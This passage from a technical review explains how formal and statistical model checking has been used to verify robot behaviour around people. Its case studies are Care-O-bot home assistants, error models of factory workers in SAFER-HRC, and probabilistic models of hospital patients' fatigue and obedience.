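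An experiment with four models would separate the causes. Each would combine either the six-option resident or the free sensors with either the full scheduler or a simple one that has no priorities or interruptions. All four would use the same language, properties and treatment of time, and cover the same period. If the kitchen property failed only with free sensors and the full scheduler, the failure would require both changes. If it also failed with free sensors and the simple scheduler, changing the environment model would be enough to cause the failure. The property would probably hold with the six-option resident and the full scheduler, because the only obvious competing task is the medicine reminder at 5 p.m.

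The simple scheduler would still need a way to choose between rules. First come, first served would give every order its turn, but an arbitrary choice could mean the scheduler never chooses the kitchen. Neither study includes this experiment, although it would take only a few seconds of computing time per check.

### When does a proof carry over?

Two models are easier to compare when one contains the other. If every run of model A is also a run of model B, any property that holds in all runs of B also holds in all runs of A, so a proof for the larger model, B, also applies to A.

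A property proved with A may fail with B because B may have extra runs, and one of them may break the property. This is why the controller in the earlier example passed with the person who always waits but failed with the one who may approach at any time. Counterexamples, unlike proofs, carry over from A to B, because a run of A that breaks the property is also a run of B.

The rule applies only to properties that must hold in every run. If a claim that something is possible, such as "the resident can get the robot into the kitchen", is true in A, it is also true in B, because the run that demonstrates it belongs to both.

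A proof that uses a less restricted model of the person covers more human behaviour, provided the robot stays the same. The two Care-O-bot models do not meet this condition because only the second robot has a scheduler. The failures in the second model therefore do not refute the earlier proofs, which still hold under the first model's assumptions that the resident does one thing an hour and nobody rings the doorbell.

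Ideally, B would contain every run of the real house. The second model comes closer to this for the household, but its robot has fewer possible behaviours than the real one. When several rules of equal priority apply, the real robot picks one at random, whereas the model always picks the same one. Dixon explains that modelling a random choice would require a separate case for every combination of rules that might apply. The eight rules with priority 40 alone give 255 combinations. The team later learned that rules of equal priority can interrupt each other, which the model does not allow. Neither gap seems to affect the three properties that held, but either could hide a fault elsewhere.

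### A household that may do anything

A very permissive model also allows runs that no real household would produce. In this one, the television can go on and off for ever, and one person can apparently sit on the sofa and open the fridge at the same moment. The search checks the robot against every move the household could make, as if the household were its opponent in a game.

When such a model produces a counterexample, the engineer has to work out what is wrong. With the endless doorbell it is the environment model, because no visitor rings for ever. With the lost sofa order it may be the robot's rules. With the fridge warning it can be the property itself. Suppose the fridge opens while the robot is answering the door, and somebody closes it before the robot has finished. The robot never gives the warning, so property 1 fails, but by then nobody needs the warning. A better property would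 accept either outcome:

G (fridge open ∧ not yet warned → F (warning given ∨ fridge closed)).

Dixon suggests making the household more realistic by modelling where the person is. The sofa sensor could then come on only when the person was near the sofa, and a similar restriction would apply to the fridge. This removes runs that are impossible for someone who lives alone, but it also removes runs in which a guest sits on the sofa while the resident opens the fridge. A proof with this human model would therefore not cover a house with a guest. The change would also not stop the endless ringing, because the bell does not depend on where the resident is.

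### Fairness assumptions

The usual remedy for endless ringing is a *fairness assumption*, which makes the checker ignore runs that postpone some event for ever. In temporal logic, G F p means that p happens infinitely often, because at every moment another p is still to come. Dixon's example, G F (doorbell rings) → G F (door answered), requires that if the bell keeps ringing for ever, someone or something keeps answering it.

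For the kitchen property, the fairness assumption must guarantee a quiet spell long enough for the robot to finish its current task and reach the kitchen. Assuming only that the bell is silent infinitely often, G F ¬(doorbell rings), is too weak because the bell could fall silent while the robot answered the door and ring again each time it set off for the kitchen. If the robot needs three steps, and q means that no rule that could displace the kitchen order applies, a suitable assumption is G F (q ∧ X q ∧ X X q). The revised property then requires the robot to reach the kitchen in every run that satisfies this assumption.

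Fairness does not help with the sofa order, because a single fridge warning is enough to lose it. It does not help with safety properties either, because a collision happens after a finite number of steps and the person can still behave fairly afterwards.

A fairness assumption is also a claim about people, and it is unusually hard to check. No observation can show that it is false, because the bell might stop tomorrow however long it has been ringing. An assumption with a limit, such as "the bell rings at most three times in ten minutes", is more useful. The house can monitor it, and an engineer may be able to derive a deadline for the robot from it. But the model then has to count rings and minutes, which adds states.

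### Proofs about events that never happen

An "if" property holds *vacuously* when its condition never comes true, as may have happened with the properties about orders in the replayed log. This can happen when engineers restrict the environment too much. The doorbell never rings in the first model, so a checker would prove both that the robot answers the bell whenever it rings and that the robot ignores the bell whenever it rings.

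By the inclusion rule, removing runs from a model can only make more properties true, and a model with no runs satisfies every property. A careless fairness assumption can exclude every run. This happens, for example, if the assumption is that the doorbell eventually stops but the model's doorbell is stuck on.

To find a run in which the condition comes true, an engineer can ask the checker to prove that it never does, for example with G ¬(doorbell rings), and look for a counterexample. This test is unnecessary for an "if" property that has already failed, because such a property can fail only where its condition comes true. The failure of property 3 therefore confirms that somebody in the second model sends the robot to the kitchen.

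The robot's own rules can also make a condition impossible. *Use and usability of software verification methods to detect behaviour interference* (Koay, Webster and colleagues, 2021) gives an example. One rule, with priority 30, sends the robot to the kitchen whenever the fridge is open. A resident then adds a rule with priority 10 that sends the robot to the sofa to report the open door if the fridge is open and someone is on the sofa. The new rule never runs, because the old rule has a higher priority and applies whenever the new one does. Any property that begins "if the robot starts the new rule" is therefore vacuously true.

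Koay and colleagues decided counterexamples would be too complicated to explain to residents. They wrote a faster check that compares the conditions and priorities of pairs of rules and warns the user about conflicts. It takes less than a second but is only partial, because it does not search the robot's runs. Twenty people tried it while teaching the robot new tasks, and the results suggest the warnings helped them understand how rules can conflict.

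### An automatic translator

The University of Hertfordshire kept changing the robot's rules, and each new set would have needed another hand-written model. *CRutoN* (Gainer, Dixon and colleagues, 2017) presented a program that automatically translates the rules into NuSMV's language. *Verification for a Robotic Assistant* (Gainer) describes the program's design and tests.

CRutoN lets the user choose which sensor readings vary freely, what values they start with and how many seconds each step represents. The user can also fix the time of day, or allow a free choice among rules of equal priority, which the hand-written model lacked. None of these settings describes a person, and CRutoN has no setting to keep one person from being in two places or to limit how often the bell rings. The resident's choices on the screen become free choices in the model.

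The time setting, for example, can easily produce either kind of error. If the user does not fix the time, it can jump to any part of the day at every step, so the model may never reach 5 p.m. or may stay there forever. If the user fixes the time at noon, the rules for the 5 p.m. medicine can never apply, so any property about what happens after one of them starts holds vacuously.

For the original 31 rules, CRutoN's model gave the same result as the hand-written one on all seven properties. This agreement is some evidence that the hand translation was right, although Gainer had studied the hand-written model closely before writing CRutoN. The sensors in both models vary freely, so the agreement is not evidence about real residents. The user had to help CRutoN only once during the translation, and it could also translate a newer set of rules. Its models had more reachable states than the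 hand-written one, partly because they change flags one at a time when the resident makes a choice on the screen.

CRutoN would also make part of the four-model experiment easier. A reading that does not vary freely keeps its starting value unless a rule changes it, so a user could in principle keep the doorbell silent and check the same robot again. The user would still have to write a resident with six options by hand. In 2020, Dixon still listed the lack of a model of the person as a limitation of this approach. The team found one small bug in the robot's rules, a wrongly set flag, by reading the rules rather than by model checking.

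## How are workers' mistakes modelled in factories?

Factory workers usually have a procedure to follow, unlike the resident in the Care-O-bot models, for whom leaving the fridge open is not a mistake. For example, a worker holds a part on a pallet while the robot drives in the screws, then lets go and steps back. Engineers plan the robot's movements assuming that the worker's hands and head will be in certain places at certain times, so departing from the procedure can make a safe movement dangerous.

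Under safety rules, engineers cannot assume that workers always follow instructions. The European Commission's proposal for new machinery rules, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Annexes to COM(2021)202* (2021), makes the manufacturer responsible for a risk assessment. It defines *reasonably foreseeable misuse* as use not intended in the instructions but "which may result from readily predictable human behaviour". The resulting 2023 regulation, published on EUR-Lex, lists both intended use and such misuse as sources of risk to workers. A risk assessment therefore needs a list of the mistakes that workers will predictably make.

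The standard procedure for the assessment, ISO 12100, has five steps, which Askarpour, Mandrioli and colleagues outline in *SAFER-HRC* (2016). Engineers define the machine's tasks and limits, identify the hazards, estimate the risk of each one, decide which risks are unacceptable, and reduce those. They then repeat the analysis, because a safeguard can create new hazards or change how workers behave. Much of this happens in meetings, where a team can overlook a hazard that arises only when the worker and the robot act in an unusual order. A model checker can check every possible order, but it covers only the mistakes that somebody has described formally.

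### The forms a mistake can take

Researchers often start from a classification by the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, who sorted mistakes by their visible form, or error phenotype, rather than their cause. Each phenotype is a departure from a planned sequence of actions. *Generating phenotypical erroneous human behavior to evaluate human–automation interaction using model checking* (Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, 2012) lists nine basic ones. The examples in the table involve an imagined worker who clamps a part to a pallet so that a robot can screw it down.

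| Error phenotype | Example |
|---|---|
| Premature start | reaching for the part before the robot has put it down |
| Delayed start | placing the clamp long after it was needed |
| Premature finish | letting go of the part before the last screw is in |
| Delayed completion | still adjusting the clamp when the robot arrives |
| Omission | never placing the clamp |
| Jump forward | inspecting the part before clamping it |
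| Jump backward | returning to the bin for a part already fetched |
| Repetition | tightening the same clamp a second time |
| Intrusion | starting on a job that belongs to the robot |

Longer mistakes are combinations of these. For example, doing two neighbouring actions in the wrong order is a jump forward followed by a jump backward. *Modeling Operator Behavior in the Safety Analysis of Collaborative Robotic Applications* (Askarpour, Mandrioli and colleagues, 2017) summarises several other combinations that R. E. Fields named in a 2001 doctoral thesis. A person undershoots by stopping an action too early, and overshoots by continuing it because they do not notice that it is complete. In side-tracking, they do part of an unrelated job and then return to the right sequence. In capture, the unrelated job replaces the right one altogether. In branching, they choose the wrong one of several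 possible sequences.

Mistakes with the same phenotype can have different causes. A worker may omit a clamp because they are tired, badly trained or in a hurry, or because the clamp has never seemed to matter. The robot encounters the same loose part in every case, so an analyst looking for hazards can model the omission once, without a theory of the worker's mind. The cause matters more for prevention, since training helps a novice but not an exhausted expert. It also affects which mistakes occur together, because an exhausted worker may well make several.

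Calling something an error also assumes that the procedure is right, but workers sometimes skip a step because it does not work in practice. *State of science evolving perspectives on human error*, a review of 60 years of research, reports doubts about how much the "human error approach" helps to explain accidents. The label matters less for a risk assessment, because the robot has to handle the skipped step whatever the worker's reason.

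### Adding mistakes to a task model automatically

Analysts first added mistakes to task-analytic models by hand, so they could include only mistakes they had already thought of. Bolton and colleagues automated this with the *Enhanced Operator Function Model*, a language for writing such models as trees, with single actions at the ends of the branches. The language has conditions for starting, repeating and completing an activity. Labels on the branches specify, for example, that actions must happen in order or that exactly one of them must happen.

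To generate mistakes, a program replaces every action in the tree with a small structure that lets the person do the right action, leave it out, repeat it, or do any other available action before it, after it or in its place. Each wrong choice adds one to a counter, and once the counter reaches a limit the analyst has set, the person makes no more mistakes. The program then translates the tree into the language of a model checker.

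The team tried this on a simplified radiotherapy machine resembling the Therac-25, which killed several patients in the 1980s. The machine has an electron-beam mode for shallow tissue and an X-ray mode for deeper tissue. The X-ray mode uses about 100 times as much current, and a device called a spreader must be in place to weaken the beam and even it out. The property to verify was

G ¬(beam fires ∧ power at X-ray level ∧ spreader out of place).

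For an operator who made no mistakes, the checker searched 1,648 states in less than a second and found that the property held. When the team allowed one mistake, the checker found a counterexample in 44 seconds. The operator intends to use the electron beam but presses X instead of E. The screen shows the X-ray settings, so the operator immediately goes back, presses E, confirms, and fires as soon as the beam is ready. By then the spreader has moved out of the way, but the power has not yet dropped, so the patient may receive a lethal dose. The power would have dropped in time if the operator had worked more slowly.

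Bolton and colleagues changed the design so that the beam becomes ready only at the correct power level. The property then held with up to four mistakes. The search with one mistake covered 114,708 states.

The number of states grows roughly exponentially with the number of mistakes allowed. In one test, the task had only two actions and the person had 16 to choose from, yet allowing eight mistakes exhausted 16 gigabytes of memory. Bolton and colleagues therefore suggest starting with one mistake and raising the limit step by step. By the inclusion rule, a proof with a limit of four mistakes also covers people who make fewer, but a proof that assumes a flawless operator does not cover any mistakes.

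The method has two gaps that matter for robots. It has no clock, so it cannot represent the four phenotypes that concern starting or finishing too early or too late. If a mistake leads to a situation for which the task model has no next step, the checker abandons that run, whereas a real operator would try something. Later work derives mistakes differently. *Generating Erroneous Human Behavior from Strategic Knowledge in Task Models*, by Bolton and Bass, derives them from a person misapplying their knowledge of when to do what. Bolton, Molinaro and Houser derive them from the ways a person can diverge from the task model.

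### A model of the worker, the robot and the room

A worker's mistake near a cobot is dangerous mainly because of where the worker is and when. SAFER-HRC, a method from the Politecnico di Milano and Italy's National Research Council, models both. The team introduced it in 2016 and extended it over the next three years. *Safety Assessment of Collaborative Robotics through Automated Formal Verification* (Vicentini, Askarpour and colleagues, 2018) describes its three main modules.

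The layout module divides the workplace into regions. For each region, it records the shape and hardness of the surfaces, whether the robot can reach the region, and whether it could trap somebody against an object there. The robot module gives each link of the arm a position, speed and force, and the operator module gives each part of the worker's body a position and speed. The cobot standard ISO/TS 15066 distinguishes eleven body regions, partly by their tolerance of pain, but the case studies merge these into as few as three. Speed and force can each be none, low, medium or high. Further formulas exclude impossible situations, such as a head and an arm at opposite ends of the room, or a robot link that goes from rest to medium speed in one step.

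The task is a set of actions, each assigned to the worker or the robot. Every action has preconditions for starting and postconditions that hold when it is complete. At each instant, an action is in one of seven states.

| State | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Not started | the preconditions do not all hold yet |
| Waiting | the preconditions hold, but the worker has not begun |
| Executing | the action is under way |
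| Safe executing | the action is under way with a risk reduction measure active |
| Hold | the action is paused |
| Done | the postconditions hold |
| Exit | the task stops because the risk is too high |

The robot begins an action as soon as its preconditions hold. Only the worker's actions can be in a waiting state, from which the worker may begin at any moment within a time limit, Δ, or not at all. This choice is nondeterministic. Vicentini and colleagues also let the worker do two actions at once, which SOAR's simulated person cannot do.

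### What the checker looks for

The team writes all of this in TRIO, a temporal logic that can express exact lengths of time. TRIO builds everything from one operator, Dist(φ, t), which means that φ holds t time units from now, or in the past if t is negative. With Alw for "always", the requirement that the robot reach its target three time units after leaving its home position is

Alw (leaves home → Dist (at target, 3)).

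A tool called Zot then performs *bounded checking*, which covers only runs up to a chosen length. Zot takes one formula for the whole system and another for the property, and searches for a run that satisfies the first but violates the second. If it finds none, the property holds for every run up to that length, but a longer run might still violate it.

The model covers two types of harmful contact. In *transient* contact, the robot strikes a body part that is free to recoil. In *quasi-static* contact, the robot presses a body part against something or traps it between two links of the arm. When a hazard occurs, the model gives it a risk of 0, 1 or 2, based on how severe the injury would be and on the sum of three scores for how often people are exposed, how probable the event is and how hard it is to avoid. Vicentini and colleagues set the starting scores high, so an unprotected contact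 hazard normally begins at 2, which is unacceptable.

Risk reduction measures lower this value. The robot can slow down or stop as the worker approaches, or it can limit its force or speed so that contact does little harm. The 2017 study required that, for every combination of robot part, body part and region,

Alw (risk < 2 ∨ (risk = 2 ∧ measure active ∧ Futr (risk < 2, 1))),

where Futr(φ, 1) means that φ holds at the next instant. High risk is therefore acceptable for one instant if a measure is active and the risk then falls. How much protection this gives depends on how long an instant lasts on the factory floor.

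### Writing a mistake as a formula

The first version of SAFER-HRC checked safety conditions attached to each action, without risk scores. It found two problems in an assembly task with a KUKA robot arm. The worker could lean in to watch the robot driving screws and be hit in the face when the arm moved back. They could also let go of the part before the robot had finished. Askarpour and colleagues added conditions that pause the robot in these situations.

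But that version's formulas also required every action to finish eventually, and a finished action stayed finished, so the model worker could not omit or repeat a step. In 2017 the team added these and other mistakes by representing the worker's decisions directly. In the formulas below, *start* means that the worker decides at this instant to begin the action, and *stop* means that they decide to end it.

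An action is late if

start ∧ SomP (Lasted (waiting, Δ)).

Lasted(φ, Δ) means that φ has held for the last Δ time units, and SomP(φ) means that φ was true at some earlier instant. The worker is therefore starting an action that has already been waiting for the full time limit.

An omission is

AlwF (¬start ∧ (waiting ∨ not started)) ∧ SomP (Lasted (waiting, Δ)).

AlwF means "at every later instant". The worker has the full time limit to begin the action but never does. Without the second half of the formula, an action that became possible just before the run ended would count as an omission.

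A repetition is

done ∧ (Past (¬done ∧ ¬stop, 1) ∨ start),

where Past(φ, 1) means that φ held one instant ago. This covers two mistakes. Either the action has just been completed and the worker carries on without noticing, or the worker decides to do it again.

Suppose Δ is 5 and the worker can begin preparing a clamp at time 10. They are on time if they begin at time 12 and late if they begin at time 20. If they never begin, they have omitted the action. If they keep adjusting the clamp after it is ready at time 25, they are repeating the action, and their hand may still be on the pallet when the robot arrives.

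A worker omits an action if they never start it. A model checker can test for this because it can examine the whole future in the model. A real robot's camera can show only that the worker has not started yet, so a measure against omissions has to respond when the worker is late.

The model treats reversed and replaced actions as early or late ones. The team made these errors possible by giving the worker's actions looser preconditions than the robot's. A robot action usually has to wait until certain other actions are done, but the worker can act as soon as they are in the right area with the right tools. The model also includes space-related errors, such as approaching the robot during an alarm, and goal-related errors, in which the worker does the right action badly. A variable that can become true at almost any time marks an action as badly done, but the model does not describe how it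 goes badly.

### A limit on the number of mistakes

Askarpour and colleagues limit the number of errors a modelled worker can make, both to keep the model manageable and to avoid many false alarms from workers who make implausibly many mistakes. The formula for the limit is AlwF (count ≤ N), where the count goes up when an error begins, so a long error counts once. Without the limit, the worker could do everything wrong. If each of twenty actions could go right or go wrong in five ways, there would be 6²⁰ combinations, or about 3.7 quadrillion. Allowing at most four errors reduces this to about 3.2 million.

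In *Formal Model of Human Erroneous Behavior for Safety Analysis in Collaborative Robotics*, Askarpour, Mandrioli and colleagues (2019) used a limit of four errors for a task of about twenty actions, which they thought reasonable for an average worker. They also suggest linking the limit to the worker's expertise, attention and vigour. The limit would be zero for a worker who scores high on all three, and would rise with each quality that falls short. This brings the causes of errors back into the model in a simple form. It also assumes that a worker with all three qualities never errs, so a proof for such a worker would cover only flawless behaviour.

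### The pallet case

The 2017 study applied the new model to a worker and a robot preparing a pallet for a machine tool. One picks and places the parts while the other drives the screws, and they can swap roles. The team set the search depth to 30, and each check took a few seconds.

Zot found a run in which the worker repeated an action and the risk of the robot trapping their arm stayed at 2 at times 14 and 15, even though risk reduction measures were active. Limiting the robot's force had been enough for a worker who made no mistakes, but not for this one, so the team chose a stronger measure that also limits speed. This is good evidence for modelling mistakes, because the earlier analysis covered this hazard but led to a protection that was too weak.

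In another run, the worker moves quickly towards the robot while it stands still in its home position. The checker did not report this, because a still robot does not count as a source of harm in the model. The team found it only by reading a run that Zot had generated in simulation mode. Askarpour and colleagues class such behaviour as "unreasonably uncommon" and compare it to a worker deliberately throwing themselves under a sharp tool, a case where no measure would help.

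The comparison is not entirely fair to the worker. The cause in the reported run was an intrusion error. The worker mistakenly began an action from another task, which took them to where the robot was. That is an ordinary mistake, and walking into a stationary sharp tool can hurt someone. The human model allowed this behaviour, but the definition of a hazard excluded it, so adding more mistakes to the model would not have made the checker report it.

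Vicentini and colleagues' definitions have a related gap. In one example, a hand and a robot link are heading for the same confined region. The model detects a quasi-static hazard if the hand arrives first but not if the robot does, even though a worker could still reach into a space where the arm is about to move again.

### Larger workplaces

The 2019 study of erroneous behaviour includes two larger cases. In one, a robot arm loads parts into a carving machine, and a worker fastens them and inspects the results. In the other, a robot on a mobile base moves between several workstations used by two workers, while other people pass through. The team used search bounds of 40 and 60 time units, and the checks took 320 to 480 seconds.

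In one run, a mistake causes a hazard several steps later. A worker stops the mobile robot to inspect a pallet, but sends the signal to resume at time 3, while still walking there. The robot begins to extend its arm, and at time 8 the worker's head and arms are in danger. An assessor who looked only at time 8 would miss the mistake, because by then the worker is standing where the inspection requires. In another run, a worker repeats an inspection while the arm is retracting and could be trapped. In both runs, the measures already in the model kept the risk low by limiting the robot's force. In the first, they also limited its speed after the early signal.

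Vicentini and colleagues analysed a very similar workplace with the mobile robot, divided into 69 locations. Before adding any safety measures, they found 27 different hazards, which occurred 60 times in all. They attributed 45 per cent to unintended behaviour, such as a worker who starts the robot's job of picking parts from a bin. A model of a worker who always followed instructions would have missed these. About 73 per cent were transient impacts, which are hard to find by hand because they can happen anywhere along the robot's path, whereas people can be crushed only in certain places.

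### Comparison with manual assessment

A manual assessment usually lists each hazard once and often protects against it with a general rule, such as always keeping the robot slow. SAFER-HRC also reports when and where each hazard occurs, so engineers can limit the robot only at those moments. Building the model took several days, and each round of checking averaged about 20 minutes. Based on some team members' experience, Vicentini and colleagues judge that this takes less effort than a thorough manual assessment. People still choose the measures, adapt the model to the workplace and approve the result.

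*Formal Verification-based Risk Assessment for Industrial Human-Robot Collaboration* (Askarpour, Mandrioli and colleagues, 2019) sets out a more formal comparison with human experts. The method counts as validated if it finds at least every hazard the experts find, assigns each a comparable risk and reduces that risk with similar measures. But the experts and the model may both overlook the same hazard, especially since the method's designers include people who carry out such assessments. The criterion also doesn't penalise false alarms, so a tool could pass while reporting many hazards that no worker would meet. Comparing the results with records of accidents and near misses would be a more independent test.

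### What the search can miss

The search bound affects how far a positive result can be trusted. For the 2016 study, Askarpour and colleagues used a bound of 100 and report that this exceeded the completeness bound, the length beyond which a longer search cannot reveal anything new. For the 2019 cases, they say only that the bounds were long enough for several repetitions of the task. This gives weaker assurance, because a fault might need more repetitions to appear.

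Coarse regions can cause both missed hazards and false alarms. A contact requires the robot link and the body part to be in the same region, so the model might miss a hand and a gripper touching across a boundary, but count two bodies at opposite ends of a large region as being in contact. Vicentini and colleagues acknowledge that the model is valid only if the regions are small enough, and they chose the sizes to suit the task. Smaller regions would make the model more accurate but slower to check. Speed is also modelled coarsely, since "low" can cover everything up to 250 mm/s.

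The model also assumes that every risk reduction measure works. When a measure requires the robot to limit its force, the force in the model is low from then on. A proof that a measure is sufficient therefore does not cover the case in which it fails, and engineers have to establish separately that the real sensors and controllers are reliable enough.

The 2016 paper acknowledges that nobody can foresee everything a worker might do, so it does not claim to find every hazard. The later error phenotypes only partly solve this problem, because they describe departures from a known task, and the model contains no task for people who cross the aisle on their way to another part of the factory.

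### Why the model has no probabilities

All these errors are nondeterministic, so the checker treats common and very rare slips alike. Askarpour and colleagues chose this approach partly because they had no realistic figures for how often workers make each mistake, and they note that an earlier study with probabilities had used fictional data. They also wanted engineers to protect workers against every erroneous situation the engineers consider relevant, however improbable. Vicentini and colleagues add that analysts could assign probabilities to the hazards after the search to decide which most need a safety measure.

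A model that leaves out the probabilities still depends on judgements about likelihood. Assessors estimate the probability of harm in the risk score from past accidents, experience and common sense. Setting the limit at four errors also means judging a fifth too rare to matter. If each of twenty actions independently had a 5 per cent chance of going wrong, this limit would exclude about 0.3 per cent of runs, but with a 15 per cent chance it would exclude about 17 per cent.

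## How is human behaviour given probabilities, and where do they come from?

The factory models did not use probabilities. Since 2020, another team at the Politecnico di Milano, with some of the same members, has used them to model patients and doctors who interact with hospital robots. If a robot has to lead a patient to a doctor's office and the patient may stop at any moment, the patient could stand in the corridor forever. Without probabilities, a model checker would return that run as a counterexample whatever the robot did. A hospital would rather know how likely the patient is to arrive within five minutes. To calculate this, the team had to assign a probability to every choice the patient makes.

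### Stochastic hybrid automata

*Formal Verification of Human-Robot Interaction in Healthcare Scenarios* (Lestingi, Askarpour and colleagues, 2020) models the person, the robot, its battery and its controller as separate *stochastic hybrid automata*. An automaton is a graph of states and transitions, like the models in the earlier sections. It is hybrid if some variables change continuously within a state, according to differential equations, and stochastic if chance decides some of the transitions or values.

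The patient's automaton has three states: standing, walking and fainted. Fatigue rises and the patient's position changes while they walk, and fatigue falls while they stand. The parts of the model exchange signals, so when the controller sends "start", the robot moves off and the patient can switch from standing to walking at the same moment. The controller reads the sensors at regular intervals. It stops the robot and the patient if the patient gets too tired, and sends the robot to recharge if the battery runs low. The mission succeeds when the robot has served everyone on its list, and fails if the battery dies or somebody faints.

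The patient in this example is a "follower". The team also wrote separate human models for a "leader", whom the robot follows, and a "recipient", who waits while the robot fetches something. The team later added three more models, for people who race the robot to an object, help it, or work closely with it on a task.

The models represent all these people as points that move at a constant speed. In the 2020 model, people can choose when to start and stop but not where to go, so the model cannot represent a patient taking a wrong turn.

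### How the model patient gets tired

Fatigue, F, runs from 0 for a fully rested person to 1 for an exhausted one. The team took its equations from work on ergonomics by Konz:

F(t) = 1 − (1 − F₀)e^(−λt) while walking,

F(t) = F₀e^(−μt) while resting.

F₀ is the fatigue at the start of the current spell of walking or resting, and t is the time since then in seconds. While the patient walks, the remaining reserve, 1 − F, shrinks by the same fraction every second. A patient with a high λ tires quickly, and one with a high μ recovers quickly. Solving the equations for t shows that walking raises fatigue from F₀ to F in (1/λ) ln((1 − F₀)/(1 − F)) seconds, and resting lowers it from F₀ to F in (1/μ) ln(F₀/F) seconds.

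Under the walking equation, fatigue (F) approaches 1 but never reaches it. The 2020 paper gives a healthy young patient with λ = 0.005 a maximum endurance of about 23 minutes, when F is 0.999. The model patient faints only when F reaches 1, so strictly speaking they can never faint.

The paper also misstates the rate at which fatigue rises as F₀λe^(−λt), which would mean that a fully rested patient never tires. Differentiating the walking equation gives (1 − F₀)λe^(−λt). This may be only a misprint, because the formula that updates the controller's fatigue reading is correct and fatigue rises in the published simulations.

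### Free will as a random draw

The model represents free will with a random number. At regular intervals the patient's automaton draws a value between 0 and a maximum, FWmax, with every value equally likely. If the value exceeds a threshold, FWth, a standing patient starts walking or a walking patient stops, whatever the controller wants. The probability of this at each draw is

p = 1 − FWth/FWmax.

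If FWmax is 100 and FWth is 98, p is 0.02. With one draw a second, a patient who sets out to walk for a minute has a 70 per cent chance of stopping at least once. With one draw every five seconds, the chance is 22 per cent. The team ties the interval between draws to the refresh period of the sensors, so faster sensors would make the modelled patient more likely to stop unless someone also changed the threshold.

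A second pair of numbers, obey and disobey, determines how likely the patient is to follow an instruction. When the controller sends "start" or "stop", the patient complies with probability obey/(obey + disobey) and otherwise carries on as before.

Each draw is independent of the last, and this assumption matters as much here as it did for the person who steps in beside a moving robot. If every patient ignores one instruction in ten at random, only one in a thousand will ignore three in a row. If instead one patient in ten is deaf or unwilling to go and the others always comply, one in ten will ignore all three. Lestingi and colleagues acknowledge that their model patient's decisions are purely random, and hope to link them to the surroundings in later versions.

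### Estimating a probability from simulated runs

These models are too complicated to search exhaustively, partly because fatigue, position and battery charge vary continuously. The team therefore uses statistical model checking. A tool called Uppaal simulates the corridor from the start, drawing random numbers where the model requires them, and records whether the patient arrives in time. It repeats this until it has enough runs, then reports a range for the probability of success.

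How many runs are enough? A standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives a safe answer. If the estimate should be within ε of the model's true probability, with at most a chance δ of being further off, it is enough to simulate

N ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²)

independent runs. For ε = δ = 0.05, this is ln(40)/0.005, or 738 runs. The number does not depend on the size of the model, which is the method's great advantage over exhaustive search. Precision is expensive, though, since halving ε to 0.025 raises the number to 2,952.

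Uppaal usually needs fewer runs because it recalculates the range as results come in and stops once the range is narrow enough. In the team's later experiments, this took between 29 and 395 runs, with the most needed when about half the runs succeeded and the fewest when they all ended the same way. If all 29 runs succeed, the range is about 0.9 to 1, which the team prints as 0.95 ± 0.05. Readers can mistake this for a result in which one run in twenty failed.

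A few hundred runs give little information about rare accidents. To be 95 per cent confident that the probability of an accident is below one in a thousand, an engineer needs about 3,000 runs without an accident. For a probability below one in a million, the engineer needs about three million.

The method also requires a probability for everything, including when a person acts. A worker in the factory models could begin an action at any moment within a time limit, but a simulator has to pick one. Where the model leaves the timing open, Uppaal treats all moments within a limit as equally likely, or uses an exponential distribution if there is no limit. If the model leaves open when a person acts, these defaults are assumptions about human behaviour.

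The range that Uppaal reports covers sampling error, which comes from simulating a limited number of runs, but not errors in the human model. Suppose a mission succeeds if the patient obeys a single instruction, and the model patient obeys with probability 0.9 while real patients obey with probability 0.7. A million runs would almost certainly give an estimate within a thousandth of 0.9. More runs would make the estimate more precise but would not correct the error of 0.2 that comes from the model.

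### Three patients in a corridor

In the main 2020 experiment, a robot leads one patient along a T-shaped hospital corridor to a doctor's office. Lestingi and colleagues repeated it with three patients who differ in walking speed and in how quickly they tire and recover. The controller stops a patient whose fatigue exceeds 0.9 and lets them continue once it falls to 0.3. The walking and resting times in the table follow from the equations and the coordinates of the corridor, where the start and destination are 11.2 metres apart in a straight line.

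| | Young, healthy | Elderly, healthy | Severe respiratory disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking speed | 18 cm/s | 8 cm/s | 5 cm/s |
| λ | 0.005 | 0.008 | 0.025 |
| μ | 0.005 | 0.0035 | 0.001 |
| Shortest possible walk | 62 s | 140 s | 224 s |
| Walking time until fatigue reaches 0.9 | 461 s | 288 s | 92 s |
| Rest needed to fall from 0.9 to 0.3 | 220 s | 314 s | 1,099 s |
| Time limit | 300 s | 300 s | 1,000 s |
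| Estimated probability of success | 0.717 to 0.817 | 0.8 to 0.9 | below 0.098 |

The third result can be predicted almost without simulation, because the patient with respiratory disease covers only 4.6 metres in 92 seconds of walking and then has to rest for longer than the time limit. The reported bound of 0.098 is what Uppaal would give if none of 29 runs succeeded.

In a longer simulation of this patient, the robot and patient stop after 200 seconds, start again at 1,200 and stop again at 1,400, before reaching the office. The 1,000-second pause is about 100 seconds shorter than the equation gives, which rounding could explain if the published times are to the nearest hundred seconds. The walking spells fit less well. The patient should reach the limit after 92 seconds when starting from rest and after 78 when starting from 0.3, but both reported spells last 200 seconds. If the patient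 had walked throughout, they would have covered 20 metres and passed the office. They probably stood still for part of each spell, which the free-will draws allow.

Oddly, the young patient does worse than the elderly one, and the paper does not explain why. Sampling error is an unlikely explanation, even though the two ranges overlap slightly. The width of the ranges suggests that each estimate rests on roughly 200 to 300 runs, in which case a difference this large would arise by chance only about one time in fifty. Fatigue does not explain it either, because both patients can reach the office well before the controller would stop them. Other differences favour the young patient, who has a shorter walk in which to stop at random and keeps up better with the robot, whose top speed is 20 cm/s.

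Something else in the model must therefore favour the slower patient. The two patients may have had different settings for free will or obedience, which the paper does not report. Or the fast patient may cause a problem in the simulation, for example by overtaking the robot or overshooting a turning point between two position updates. Rerunning the experiment with only the walking speed changed would help distinguish these explanations. Until then, designers have reason to be wary of treating the first two results as facts about young and elderly patients.

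Some of the inputs are also hard to believe. A healthy adult walks at about 140 cm/s, nearly eight times as fast as the young patient in the model, yet the patient is 90 per cent exhausted after less than eight minutes. The speed may have suited a slow robot, but the modelled patient is not typical of a young person crossing a hospital.

A further experiment shows why one simulated run is not enough. The robot fetches an item for one person and then follows another, starting with its battery at 11 per cent. In the published run it recharges and finishes after about 1,700 seconds. Yet the estimated probability of finishing within 2,000 seconds is only 0.4 to 0.5, so the published run was one of the quicker ones. (The estimate took about six and a half hours to compute, compared with four and a half minutes when the battery started full.)

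### A real robot and virtual patients

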